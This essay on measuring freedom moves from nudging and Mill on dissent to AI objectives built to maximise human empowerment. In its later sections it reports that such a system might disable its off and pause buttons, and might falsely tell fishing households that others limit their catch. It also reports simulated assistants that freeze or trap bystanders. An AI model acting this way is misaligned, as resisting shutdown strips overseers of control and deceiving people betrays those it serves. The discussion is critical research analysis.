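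Someone who wants to measure autonomy could try to include this influence. Schubert (2015) treats autonomy as a capacity that people have to a greater or lesser degree, so a nudge could reduce it without removing it. But the share of people whose behaviour changes is a poor measure of the damage. A leaflet with excellent arguments for saving might persuade the same 37 in 100 employees without reducing their autonomy. To distinguish the leaflet from a trick, the measurer has to judge how people made up their minds, which can't be done by counting their options.

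### Nudges that adapt to each person

Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, argues that data about individuals makes nudging far more powerful. A cafeteria's layout is fixed and the same for everyone, and a speed hump is the same for every driver, including the driver of an ambulance. Google Maps, by contrast, gives each driver a suggestion and, if she ignores it, works out a new one from her current position and the traffic. An online service can similarly keep adjusting what each person sees in response to their behaviour and to trends among all its users, and a single change can affect millions of people at once.

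Yeung discusses an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions they saw would affect what they posted. Critics called this emotional manipulation. Facebook said it was trying to improve its service and that users had consented by accepting its terms. Yeung finds the appeal to consent weak, because few people read such terms. One estimate is that reading every privacy policy a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. Users who agree to share data also haven't thereby agreed to be deceived. She argues that a company that wanted to fill people's feeds with material favouring its preferred candidates would have to tell them so plainly. Users who stayed after reading such a notice might count as having consented, but most would not read it.

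A defender of nudging can reply that personalised treatment is sometimes more respectful. Thaler and Sunstein admit that automatic enrolment may harm employees who are very short of cash. A personalised default could leave those employees out of the plan and still enrol the rest. This reply works best when people set the goal themselves, as a driver does when she types in her destination, and much less well when someone else has chosen it. Yeung's *Algorithmic regulation* describes systems that continually collect data and refine their own operations to attain a "pre-specified goal". If residents object to the goal itself, their resistance may only help such a system find a better way to reach it.

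### Changing what people want

Suppose a town can afford either a library or a swimming pool. Of its 100 residents, 60 want the library and 40 want the pool, so the library would satisfy more people. The mayor prefers the pool and runs a campaign that converts 50 of the library's supporters. Now the pool would satisfy 90 people. An official who wanted to satisfy as many preferences as possible should approve of the campaign, even if the pool is no better than the library.

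Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects to maximising the satisfaction of preferences, partly because people may have adapted their preferences to oppression, and because a government could produce pleasure or satisfaction in passive citizens, for example by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He mainly criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes building AI systems that satisfy human preferences. Russell recognises part of the problem, warning that an algorithm rewarded for clicks may change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

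The maximiser could count only the preferences people had before anyone tried to influence them. That would condemn the mayor's campaign, but also a school that taught a bored teenager to love chemistry. Counting only later preferences would justify the school, but also any successful indoctrination. Requiring an improvement by both standards would rule out helping someone to leave a cult she wants to stay in.

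Asking how the change came about is more promising. On Christman's account of autonomy, a change is acceptable if people would not feel alienated from it once they understood its history. The campaign would probably pass this test if the mayor gave honest arguments and fail if he hid the cost of the pool. But the test limits the methods officials may use, and it can't be derived from the number of satisfied residents.

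Maximising freedom instead of satisfaction removes the incentive to change people's desires, provided that the measure of freedom ignores what they want. But it gives no reason not to change them, because the score stays the same. AI assistants that maximise human power face a related problem.

### Hayek and unforeseen benefits

Friedrich Hayek thought that people would lose freedom even if officials were honest and left people's desires alone. In the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), he argued that judging each restriction on its own merits favours the restriction, because its benefits are usually easy to foresee. The benefits of freedom include future discoveries and inventions, which nobody can list in advance. An official who compares the two therefore counts nearly all the benefits of the restriction but misses many of the benefits of freedom. A series of sensible-looking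 decisions can add up to a great loss of freedom that nobody intended. Hayek concluded that governments should treat freedom as a principle and not give it up for particular advantages.

A contributor to Cato Unbound fears that nudging will follow a similar path. Once automatic enrolment is normal, the writer argues, a minimum contribution will seem like a reasonable compromise, and eventually so will a compulsory plan. The writer compares this to smoking bans, which began on aeroplanes and later spread to bars. The comparison shows that small restrictions can lead to much larger ones, but not that the larger ones are wrong, since many people think the later bans were justified too.

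Economists' concept of "option value", the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, offers a possible answer to Hayek. An official could include an estimate of it in every comparison. Suppose each of 1,000 proposed restrictions has a foreseeable benefit of 1 point and a 1 in 10,000 chance of blocking a discovery worth 50,000 points. An official who ignores discoveries will approve all of them, for a gain of 1,000 points and an expected loss of 5,000. If she subtracts 5 points from the benefit of each restriction, she will reject them all, without needing to know what anyone would have discovered.

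Case-by-case comparison therefore doesn't have to be biased against freedom, but the official would struggle to find out that the right allowance is 5. If she looked back at 1,000 cases in which people had kept their freedom, she would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no great discovery, and might then set the allowance at zero. She would learn little from past restrictions either, because nobody records inventions that were never made. She could learn something from places with different rules, though these usually differ in other ways too. And since one discovery often leads to another, the thousandth restriction may do more damage than the first.

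If nobody can say anything about the size of the unforeseen benefits, Hayek can't know that they outweigh the foreseen ones. He has to rely on a rough judgement that free societies learn more, and an official could use the same judgement to set a generous allowance. His argument is strongest as a warning that officials will probably set the allowance too low. The argument does much less to protect freedoms that are unlikely to lead to any discovery, such as a small sect's freedom to repeat an old prayer.

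### A benevolent governor

Republicans would say that a governor whom nobody can check dominates people even if she gets all these estimates right and always acts on them for the public good. If she can secretly change the defaults for a whole population, her power is unchecked, however good the defaults are. The option to leave a pension plan doesn't solve the problem if she can abolish that option. IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging* raises a similar worry that people would be subject to government by algorithm without having any meaningful control over it.

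Pettit replies that freedom from domination can itself be a public goal. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that the state should promote it, in keeping with his general view that values should be promoted. A governor who adopted this goal would have to count her own unchecked power as a failure. She would need to submit to elections and courts, and give citizens ways to contest her decisions. Pettit compares these institutions to antibodies. Having the right antibodies is what it means to be immune, rather than something that causes immunity later. Similarly, a governor can't use courts to free people from domination and then close the courts.

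This improves on maximising satisfaction or options, because the governor's target now includes limits on her own power. But it still allows some trades. Suppose that employers dominate 1,000 workers, and that the governor could free them permanently if no court could overrule her for five years. During those years she would dominate all 10,000 citizens. Whether she should do it depends on how the measure weighs a short period of domination for everyone against a lifetime of it for some. Pettit could reply that rulers with emergency powers often keep them, so the trade would usually be a bad one. A constraint against unchecked power would rule it out however likely she was to give the power up.

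### Making disobedience impossible

Citizens can also check a government by disobeying it. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, compares two ways to slow traffic. A government can set a speed limit and punish drivers who break it, or it can require cars that cannot exceed the limit. Following the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, he calls the second approach technological management. A speed limit is addressed to people who can understand a rule and decide whether to follow it, whereas a speed limiter works whether or not the driver knows about it. Lucy acknowledges that the limiter looks very attractive, since it would prevent deaths and court cases with little apparent moral objection.

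He then imagines replacing large parts of private law with technology. Contracts execute automatically. Geofences (virtual boundaries) keep people off other people's property, and a secure digital register determines who owns what. Infallible self-driving cars and AI surgeons end most negligence claims. People would seem to have less agency, in the sense of deliberate engagement with the world and some control over their place in it. Nobody would decide whether to keep a contract, and nobody could dispute an entry in the register unless its designers had provided a way to do so.

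Lucy considers three objections to this conclusion. One is that people would use their agency elsewhere once machines had taken over the chores. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, given how little respect technology companies have shown for their users' agency and privacy. Another is that the machines would gain whatever agency the people lost. He accepts that machines can have agency in a thin sense, but he regards them as tools whose value depends on their usefulness to others, so he thinks the transfer would still be a loss.

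The remaining objection is that nobody can count agency. Lucy replies by counting the actions open to a person, as Steiner and Carter do to measure freedom. In his example, one person can walk down a street, take a glass of orange juice from somebody's premises and walk away. A geofence stops another person from taking the juice, so she has two opportunities for agency instead of three.

Carter's formula gives a similar result for speeding. A driver who can choose whether to speed today and whether to drive tomorrow has four possible combinations, assumed here to be equal in extent. If police catch one speeding driver in ten and ban them from driving the next day, the combination of speeding and driving tomorrow has a probability of 0.9 and the other three have a probability of 1, so her score is 3.9/4, or about 0.98. A speed limiter rules out both combinations that include speeding, which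 reduces her score to 0.5.

But a maximiser has to count everyone's agency, including that of the people speeding drivers would kill. Suppose limiters reduce the agency of 100,000 drivers by 1 unit each and prevent ten deaths, each of which would have taken away 20,000 units from the victim. Total agency then rises by 100,000 units. Lucy says his intuitive answer assumes everything else stays the same, and with speeding it doesn't. A government that maximised agency might therefore introduce a great deal of technological management.

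He claims only that the measurement is possible in principle, and notes the irony that it would be easiest in a society that monitored everyone's movements. He also asks why anybody should regret losing the opportunity to break the law, and suggests that agency may be valuable even when people use it badly. A more practical reason to keep disobedience possible is that some laws are unjust. In 1955 Rosa Parks broke the segregation rules on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, by refusing to give up her seat, and her arrest led to a boycott of the city's buses. She couldn't have done this if the bus had enforced the rules automatically. Lucy mentions that Carter's method leaves out cases of refraining from action, so it might not count a refusal to move. The argument from unjust laws applies strongly to rules about who may sit or assemble where, and hardly at all to speed limiters.

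### Mill on silencing opinions

John Stuart Mill gave the classic arguments for protecting dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). An opinion that a government silences may be true, and the government can deny this only by assuming that it is infallible. Even a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth. If the accepted opinion is wholly true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it. Eventually they may repeat it without knowing what it means.

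Mill thought that even a wise and well-meaning ruler should not suppress dissent. He admired the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius more than almost any other ruler, yet Marcus Aurelius authorised the persecution of Christians because he believed that Christianity would damage society. Mill also denied that truth always survives persecution, so a government that suppresses a true opinion can't count on hearing it again.

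These arguments are especially relevant to a government with a numerical target. It can use its own data to find better ways of reaching the target, but it may never learn from the data that the target is a bad one. Someone has to tell it, and officials who have spent years improving the figures may notice the problem later than other people do.

Most of Mill's reasons for protecting dissent are about how it benefits everyone, including people who never dissent. He said he would not rely on any idea of rights that was independent of utility. But he also wrote that all mankind would have no more right to silence one person than that person would have to silence all mankind, which sounds like the view of someone who doesn't add up interests. Sunstein and Thaler describe *On Liberty* as a mix of claims about autonomy and claims about consequences. These two kinds of claim can lead to different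 conclusions when a government asks how much dissent it needs.

### A quota of dissent

Suppose each critic of a new policy has a 14 per cent chance of spotting its worst flaw, independently of the others. With 20 critics, the chance that at least one will spot it is 95 per cent, and a twenty-first would add only 0.7 percentage points. If criticism causes delay or unrest, a planner might license 20 critics and silence everyone else.

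A quota like this would lose some of the benefits Mill had in mind. The planner would be tempted to choose polite critics who think as she does and so tend to miss the same flaws. She might also reduce their number as she became more confident in the policy, although critics are supposed to test that confidence. Choosing the critics by lottery and fixing their number in advance would deal with both problems.

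A quota of 20 licensed critics would still not give anyone a right to dissent. The planner could turn away a twenty-first critic on the grounds that there is already enough criticism. If people have a right to dissent, that is no answer, because each person may speak whether or not anyone needs to hear them. Nor can another critic's speech make up for silencing that person, any more than a permitted protest about bus fares could have replaced Rosa Parks's protest. A right also covers objections to the quota itself. Even the licensed critics may speak only for as long as the planner lets them.

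### Why a maximiser might keep firm rights

Many consequentialists would say that a sensible planner should protect dissent with firm rights, because she will get worse results if she decides case by case. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 speeches are dangerous. Officials with the power to ban speeches ban nine of these, but also 5 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 50. If stopping a dangerous speech does four times as much good as banning a harmless one does harm, the officials do 36 units of good and 50 of harm, so it would be better if they had no such power.

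This defence depends heavily on the numbers. If stopping a dangerous speech does six times as much good, the benefit rises to 54 and the power is worth having. The power is also worth having if an algorithm cuts mistaken bans from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, since it would then ban only about five harmless speeches. Better prediction therefore weakens this argument for free speech. Mill's point about infallibility still holds, however, because it is hard to check the accuracy of a system that stops people from hearing the speeches it classes as dangerous.

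Pettit has a defence that doesn't rely on officials making mistakes. In *The Consequentialist Can Recognise Rights* (1988), he argued that some benefits are available only if the person in power gives up the option of recalculating. A journalist who knows that a ministry will review her freedom whenever the figures change must keep worrying about it, even if every review goes in her favour. To give her any security, the ministry must bind itself not to reconsider.

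This argument does have a gap, because a violation nobody discovers doesn't make anyone feel less secure. The minister's secret bargain with the mob was one such case, and people who believe in constraints will still say that she wronged the man she jailed. A consequentialist can answer that real officials are rarely certain of keeping such secrets, and that officials who look for these opportunities will do a lot of damage. If that is right, both sides have reason to support much the same constitution, with courts that stop the government from trading away a citizen's freedom of speech.

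### The Habermas Machine

One experiment shows how an algorithm can handle minority views when its aim is agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a system to maximise a group's approval of a written statement. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people would reach agreement if they reasoned together under ideal conditions. The system ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so the experiment is little guide to how well current models would perform, but the system's objective is of more lasting interest.

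Small groups of people in the United Kingdom, typically five at a time, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had these steps:

1. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the best drafts.
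3. The participants ranked these statements themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner.
4. The system produced revised statements in light of the criticisms, and the participants voted again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one of them, a member of each group acted as mediator, with training and the promise of a bonus for writing the group's preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but participants' endorsement of them was still stronger when Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length.

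In three further groups of participants, between 64 and 68 per cent preferred the revised statement to the original. To test whether this was only because they had put effort into criticising the original, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank revised statements, only some of which took the criticisms into account. The statements that took them into account ranked higher, so the criticisms did improve the result as participants judged it.

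The evidence on minorities is more mixed. Tessler and colleagues report that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority position. Outside raters judged that the machine's statements captured the majority view better than the human mediators' did, but found no significant difference in whether they included the minority view. After the discussions, groups were less divided and more supportive of the majority position. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not become less divided.

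The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of people who agreed with a position minus the percentage who disagreed. A group split three to two scores 20, and if it becomes unanimous it scores 100. The score is the same whether the two dissenters heard a better argument or gave in, and whether or not they had been right. Tessler and colleagues found that biases in the AI did not account for the shifts in opinion, but Mill's worry would remain even with an unbiased mediator, because a group can agree on a mistake.

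A minority's objection also has no guaranteed place in the final statement. The system includes it if doing so is likely to win approval, so the minority is more like a licensed critic than someone with a right to speak. A mediator could easily change this by publishing the dissent of anyone who rejected the group's statement alongside it, as courts often do with their judgments. The mediator could still seek as much approval as possible for the statement, and readers would learn who disagreed and why.

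Later work has examined how the system could be extended and what it leaves out. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), by Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, explored training language models to stand in for individual people in such exercises, and reported that it was feasible. These stand-ins could make discussions much larger, but they would be least reliable for someone who had just changed her mind or thought of a new objection. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* examines whether AI could help combine wide participation, political equality and serious discussion, and concludes that this needs further empirical, technical and theoretical work. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. In the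 experiment's main procedure, participants wrote to the machine in private and never had to answer one another, so a dissenter could influence the wording but had no chance to persuade anyone face to face.

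## AI systems built to maximise human power and choice

The Habermas Machine maximises people's approval of a written statement. Other researchers want AI systems to maximise how much people can do, whatever they approve of or want. This treats freedom as a quantity more literally than any government has, because the designer has to write a formula for it and the machine then acts on that formula.

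### Empowerment

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment, a measure in bits of how much an agent's actions can affect its future states. As Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, set it out, the formula is

empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's next n actions, S is the state of the world n steps later, and I is the mutual information between them. Mutual information is the uncertainty about S before anyone knows A, minus the uncertainty that remains once they do. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions.

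Suppose Omar stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If he picks a door at random, he is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms, so his sister, who is outside, has 2 bits of uncertainty about where he is. Learning which door he picked removes all of that uncertainty, so his empowerment is 2 bits. If guards take him to a random room whichever door he picks, learning his choice removes none of her uncertainty and his empowerment is zero, even though he might still end up in any of the four rooms.

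When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results, so it ranks situations by counting, as in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. Two doors to the same room count as one result, which is an improvement on counting actions, but someone still has to decide which results are different. Shoppers will score much higher than worshippers if the designer's model of a town records every brand of soap on the shelves but has a single entry for "at a place of worship".

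Klyubin's measure of empowerment can be applied to the machine itself, but Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would be a general power-seeker. The assistants discussed here try to increase a human's empowerment instead. This approach is attractive because the assistant doesn't need to know what the human wants. For example, a robot that clears both exits from a room helps a person whichever exit they were going to use.

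Exact empowerment is very hard to calculate, so researchers have used substitutes. Du and colleagues (2020) simulated random moves by the person and measured how varied the end points were, according to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) counted the choices available to another agent. Myers and colleagues (2024) used "effective empowerment", which Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define as the same mutual information used in exact empowerment, but without the maximum.

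Dropping the maximum makes the calculation easier, but the resulting measure, effective empowerment, depends on what a person actually does. A woman who goes to the same church every Sunday scores zero for her Sundays, because her actions are completely predictable and so carry no information. Klyubin's original definition would still count everywhere else she could have gone, which is closer to what most people mean by freedom.

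### From goals to bits

Heitzig and Potham object that Klyubin's measure does not show whether people can attain goals and does not account for their mistakes. It also provides no way to combine several people's scores. Heitzig and Potham's own objective has several layers.

It starts with a list of goals that each person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which Priya is a nurse. The AI system doesn't know or guess which goals anyone really has. It does need a model of how each person would behave if they had each goal, including the mistakes they would make. For each goal it calculates

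C = 1 if the goal is already attained, and otherwise C = γ × (the expected value of C one step later)

where γ is slightly less than 1, so that delay counts against a goal. If γ is 0.9 and Priya would certainly be a nurse in two steps' time, C is 0.81.

Her individual power is then

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

with one term for each goal on the list.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of this second formula from axioms. One axiom is that being able to attain a few goals reliably is better than having a vague chance at many. This requires an exponent above 1, and they give separate reasons for choosing 2. A choice between two certain outcomes is then worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, is worth 0 bits, because four times ½² is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Another axiom is that delaying all of a person's goals equally should not change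 how situations rank, and only a power of C satisfies it. The logarithm comes from requiring that the values for separate parts of a person's life add up. If Priya can attain any of 4 goals at work and, independently, any of 8 at home, there are 32 combinations, and her 5 bits are the sum of 2 and 3.

Under another of the axioms, neutrality, power depends on how attainable the goals are, and not on which goals they are. If a town closes its only temple and opens a second sandwich shop, a resident who could reach either keeps the same power score. Charles Taylor's complaint about counting traffic lights applies here. So does Onora O'Neill's problem, since a designer who lists fifty kinds of lunch as separate goals makes lunch fifty times as important as a goal listed once. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may come in many more variations than others. In an appendix they suggest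 treating every possible state of the world model as a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides up the world.

The exponent also gives oddly different scores to two people who have no control at all. If the same thing happens to Rashid whatever he does, he scores 0 bits. If a fair lottery decides which of four things happens to Sofia, whatever she does, each has a C of ¼, the squares add up to ¼, and she scores −2 bits. An AI system could therefore raise Sofia's score by 2 bits by fixing the lottery in advance, without giving her any say in the result. Heitzig and Potham reasonably describe her as someone over whom "nature" has all the power, but it is hard to see why Rashid is any better off.

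### Adding up people

To combine everyone's scores at a given moment, the objective uses

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

where I₁ is the first person's power, I₂ is the second person's, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how much inequality matters. It is easiest to think of each term in the brackets as a penalty for a person's lack of power. When ξ is 1, the penalty is 1 for someone with 0 bits, ½ for someone with 1 bit, ¼ for 2 bits and ⅛ for 3 bits. The AI system tries to make the penalties add up to as little as possible.

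This form also depends largely on axioms. The most important one has two versions. In one, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement; in the other, some losses are too great for an equally powerful person's gains to make up for. Either version leads to this form when combined with the axioms about delay and independence. Under another axiom, the weight given to a person approaches zero as their power grows without limit, so the system has little reason to help anyone who is already very powerful.

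Suppose three people, Amy, Bo and Cal, have 1 bit each, meaning that each can be sure of attaining either of two goals. Suppose also that ξ is 1 and that the AI system can remove Amy's last choice to give Bo and Cal more.

| Situation | Amy | Bo | Cal | Sum of penalties | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.5 | −0.58 |
| Small gain for Bo and Cal | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.5 | −0.58 |
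| Larger gain for Bo and Cal | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1.25 | −0.32 |

The total stays the same if Bo and Cal reach 2 bits each, which means four attainable goals each. If both can attain more than four, the total rises, so leaving Amy with no choice at all scores higher.

This is consistent with Heitzig and Potham's proof that, if everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to k other people can make up for one person's loss of her last bit, provided that k is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 1, k can be at most 1, so Amy is safe from a trade that benefits Bo alone but not from one that benefits Bo and Cal. The earlier version of the proposal suggested setting ξ to at least 1, for example exactly 1, to protect a person's "last" bit of power, but 1 is already too low for a group of three.

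Designers could choose a higher ξ. A value of 20 would protect Amy's last choice against gains to a million other people, and 33 would protect it against gains to everyone else alive. But a formula with such a high ξ gives almost all the weight to the people with the least power. At 20, a small gain for one person with 1 bit would justify an equally small loss for each of about a million people with 2 bits. People who found the original trade unfair to Amy may also object to this one.

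Suppose Amy has 1 bit of power and Dan has none. If the system takes away Amy's only choice and gives Dan 1.1 bits, the penalties fall whatever the value of ξ, because the two have changed places and the one with power now has slightly more. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since Amy and Dan don't start out equal. Any objective that ranks more power above less, regardless of who holds it, will favour the swap. By the argument from the separateness of persons, the swap is wrong because nobody compensates Amy. Heitzig and Potham suggest that minimal individual rights can justify their strong aversion to inequality, but their objective gives Amy's choice little of the protection expected of a right, since she keeps it only until someone worse off could gain more power than she would lose.

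### Time, risk and soft maximisation

The last layer combines the values of P at different times and under uncertainty:

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γ₂ × 2^(−ηP₁) + γ₂² × 2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ]

Here P₀ is the value of P now, P₁ is its value one step later, E is the average over possible futures, and γ₂ is the system's own discount factor. A higher η increases the penalty for a bad period followed by a good one, and a higher ρ increases the penalty for uncertainty. With η and ρ both set to 1 and γ₂ very close to 1, two periods at 3 bits produce a total penalty of about 0.25, so they are better than one period at 5 bits and one at 1 bit, which have the same average but produce a total penalty of about 0.53.

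The axioms settle less at this stage than at the earlier ones:

| Step | What the axioms settle | What the designers choose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attaining a goal | It depends on the average of some function of later chances | The simplest function |
| One person's power | The logarithm of a sum of powers of C | An exponent of 2 |
| Everyone's power now | The sum of penalties | How much inequality matters (ξ) |
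| Power over time | One of three forms | The form that favours steady power |
| Power under uncertainty | One of three forms | The form that avoids risk |

So someone could accept all the axioms and still build quite different machines.

After calculating L, the system picks an action at random instead of always taking the one with the highest expected value. The probability of each action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the value in bits that the system expects from the action and β sets how strictly it maximises. If one action is 1 bit better than another, the system is twice as likely to pick it when β is 1 and 32 times as likely when β is 5.

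Heitzig and Potham have two reasons for this "soft" maximisation. The system's model of the world may be wrong, so an action that looks empowering may not be. Their formula also almost certainly misses some subtle but important aspects of power, and full maximisation might push those to terrible levels. They are sensible to concede this, but softness is a rather blunt remedy because it makes the system deviate from the best-scoring action whether or not the score is wrong. The system's choice also depends on how the designers list the actions. If β is 1 and one good action is 3 bits better than each of 1,000 mediocre ones, the system will choose the good one less than 1 per cent of the time.

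They also mention using L as a limit instead of a goal. An assistant could then serve its owner in any way that didn't reduce long-term human power. Unlike Nozick's side constraints, this limit applies only to the total, so the assistant could still take choice away from Amy if it gave enough to Bo and Cal.

### What such a system would do

Heitzig and Potham work out how their system would behave in several simple situations, and much of the behaviour is attractive.

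In this model, a system that maximised human power would keep menus short, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a long list. Each extra option lowers a person's chance of getting any particular thing, and at some point that loss outweighs the benefit of having another option. If the exponent in the power formula is 2, the best number of options is about e^b − 1, where b measures how accurately the person chooses. When b is 3, that is about 19 options. A system that maximised Klyubin's empowerment would offer as many as possible. However, a person choosing from 19 options would pick the one she meant to pick only about 53 per cent of the time, so she might still want a shorter menu.

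The system would sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong instruction 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the outcome to her by 1 per cent. If the system obeys immediately, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891. Asking her to confirm once raises this to 0.964, but asking twice gives only 0.958, so the system should ask once and then obey.

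The system would also make binding commitments about how it will respond to instructions, since people can plan better if they know what it will do. Pettit gave a similar reason for a ministry to bind itself not to reconsider a journalist's freedom. Unlike the ministry, the system commits itself to whichever policy scores highest on its objective, so its commitment doesn't protect anyone if that objective is bad.

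A more worrying result comes from a model in which people can press one button to pause the system or another to destroy it. For most settings, the system disables the destroy button, because permanently losing its help would reduce human power. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables that too if people are likely to press it often or would lose a lot of power while the system was off. So the more people depend on the system, the more likely it is to stop them switching it off. Republicans would call this domination even if the system never did anything its users disliked, because it would still control whether they could stop it.

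An AI system built to maximise human power might also deceive people about each other. In a fishing village where every household would limit its catch if it thought the others did, the system could tell each household, falsely, that nearly everyone else was already doing so. The fish would recover and everyone could attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham say that their system might manipulate beliefs in such situations, and they suggest lowering its score when people's beliefs about each other are wrong. That would give the system less reason to lie, but a big enough gain in power would still outweigh the penalty.

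The objective also doesn't protect people's actual desires. Suppose Mina could succeed as a poet or as a dentist, and the system steers her towards dentistry until she loses interest in poetry. Her score is unchanged as long as she would still succeed as a poet if she wanted to. Like other measures that ignore desires, the objective gives the system no incentive either to change her desires or to leave them alone.

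All of this comes from reasoning about models with very few people and options, and no formal analysis supports some of the predictions, including the one about deception. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

### People the assistant isn't helping

Most work on empowering assistants considers one assistant and one person. Yang and colleagues added a bystander. In their simulations, a user and a bystander walk around a five-by-five grid towards goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. Walls and boxes get in the way, and an assistant can move the boxes. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

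They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four types of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

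The objective made no significant difference for the two weaker assistants but a large one for the two stronger ones. When the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, the goal-inferring version left him worse off in 96 of the 100 layouts. Yang and colleagues think it treated his movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze him to remove that noise. The empowering version had less reason to freeze anyone, because its calculations assumed that the bystander moved at random. This favours empowerment, but the advantage comes more from a modelling assumption than from any concern for the bystander, whose power was not part of either objective.

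They also prove a theorem about when this kind of harm occurs. A trade-off is an action that raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. Suppose that, over time, the trained assistant makes 10 more trade-offs than the random one would, and that each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, for a total of at least 2 bits. If everything else the assistant does gives back at most 1 bit, the bystander must end up at least 1 bit worse off. The theorem only adds up gains and losses, and doesn't predict how often assistants will behave this way. But it shows that an assistant can cause this harm without malice if its objective leaves somebody out.

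The assistants caused harm in several ways. One stayed on the bystander's goal. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In some layouts, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box that trapped him. Whether this last case counts as a loss depends on the comparison. The trained assistant looks harmful beside one acting at random, which would sometimes free him by accident, but he has lost nothing compared with having no assistant. For defenders of negative liberty, the answer would also depend on who put the box there.

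The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. In another set of layouts, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. With more than one bystander, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do.

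The simulations show that an assistant can increase one person's options at another's expense without its designers intending it, and that the choice of objective affects how often this happens. The percentages can't be used to predict how often real assistants will disempower people. The program that generated the layouts started the user in a cramped position with boxes alongside, which gave the assistant plenty to do. The researchers estimated empowerment only three steps ahead, and their bystander never learned to avoid the assistant or complain about it. They have in mind cases like an AI scheduler that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for one manager, but colleagues in a real office would soon notice.

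### Language models that stop and let people choose

Ellis and colleagues have used a version of empowerment to train language models that help people write code. They reason that a programmer has little influence over the future while typing predictable lines, so an assistant should write those lines and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

To find those points, they took programs from an existing collection and used a language model to estimate how likely each stretch of text was, given what came before. They trained the assistant to continue to the end of the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold. Under some assumptions, the programmer's effective empowerment can be no greater than the unpredictability of her next piece of text. It can be lower, since someone hitting keys at random would be very unpredictable but have no useful control over the program.

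In tests where another language model played the programmer, a small assistant trained this way more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 human programmers. Each tried the new assistant and an ordinary one that was limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. The results were:

| Measure | Trained to empower | Ordinary |
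|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

78 per cent of participants said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. This is encouraging, but the human study can't rule out the simpler explanation that people like an assistant that interrupts them less. The ordinary assistant had received no special training, so it would have been useful to compare the empowering one with an assistant trained only to make fewer and shorter suggestions. The tasks were also competition problems with clear right answers, so the programmer's goal was never in doubt.

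*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests general-purpose assistants instead. It uses language models to write questions from imaginary users and to grade the answers on six behaviours that bear on human agency. Support for agency was low to moderate overall, and it did not consistently improve as models became more capable or better at following instructions. Models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding the manipulation of users' values. In Prunkl's terms, an assistant can support people's agency while failing to protect their authenticity. The overall score would badly mislead a user who cares mainly about not being manipulated. These results describe the models of 2025, and the language models used as graders may share the faults they are meant to detect.

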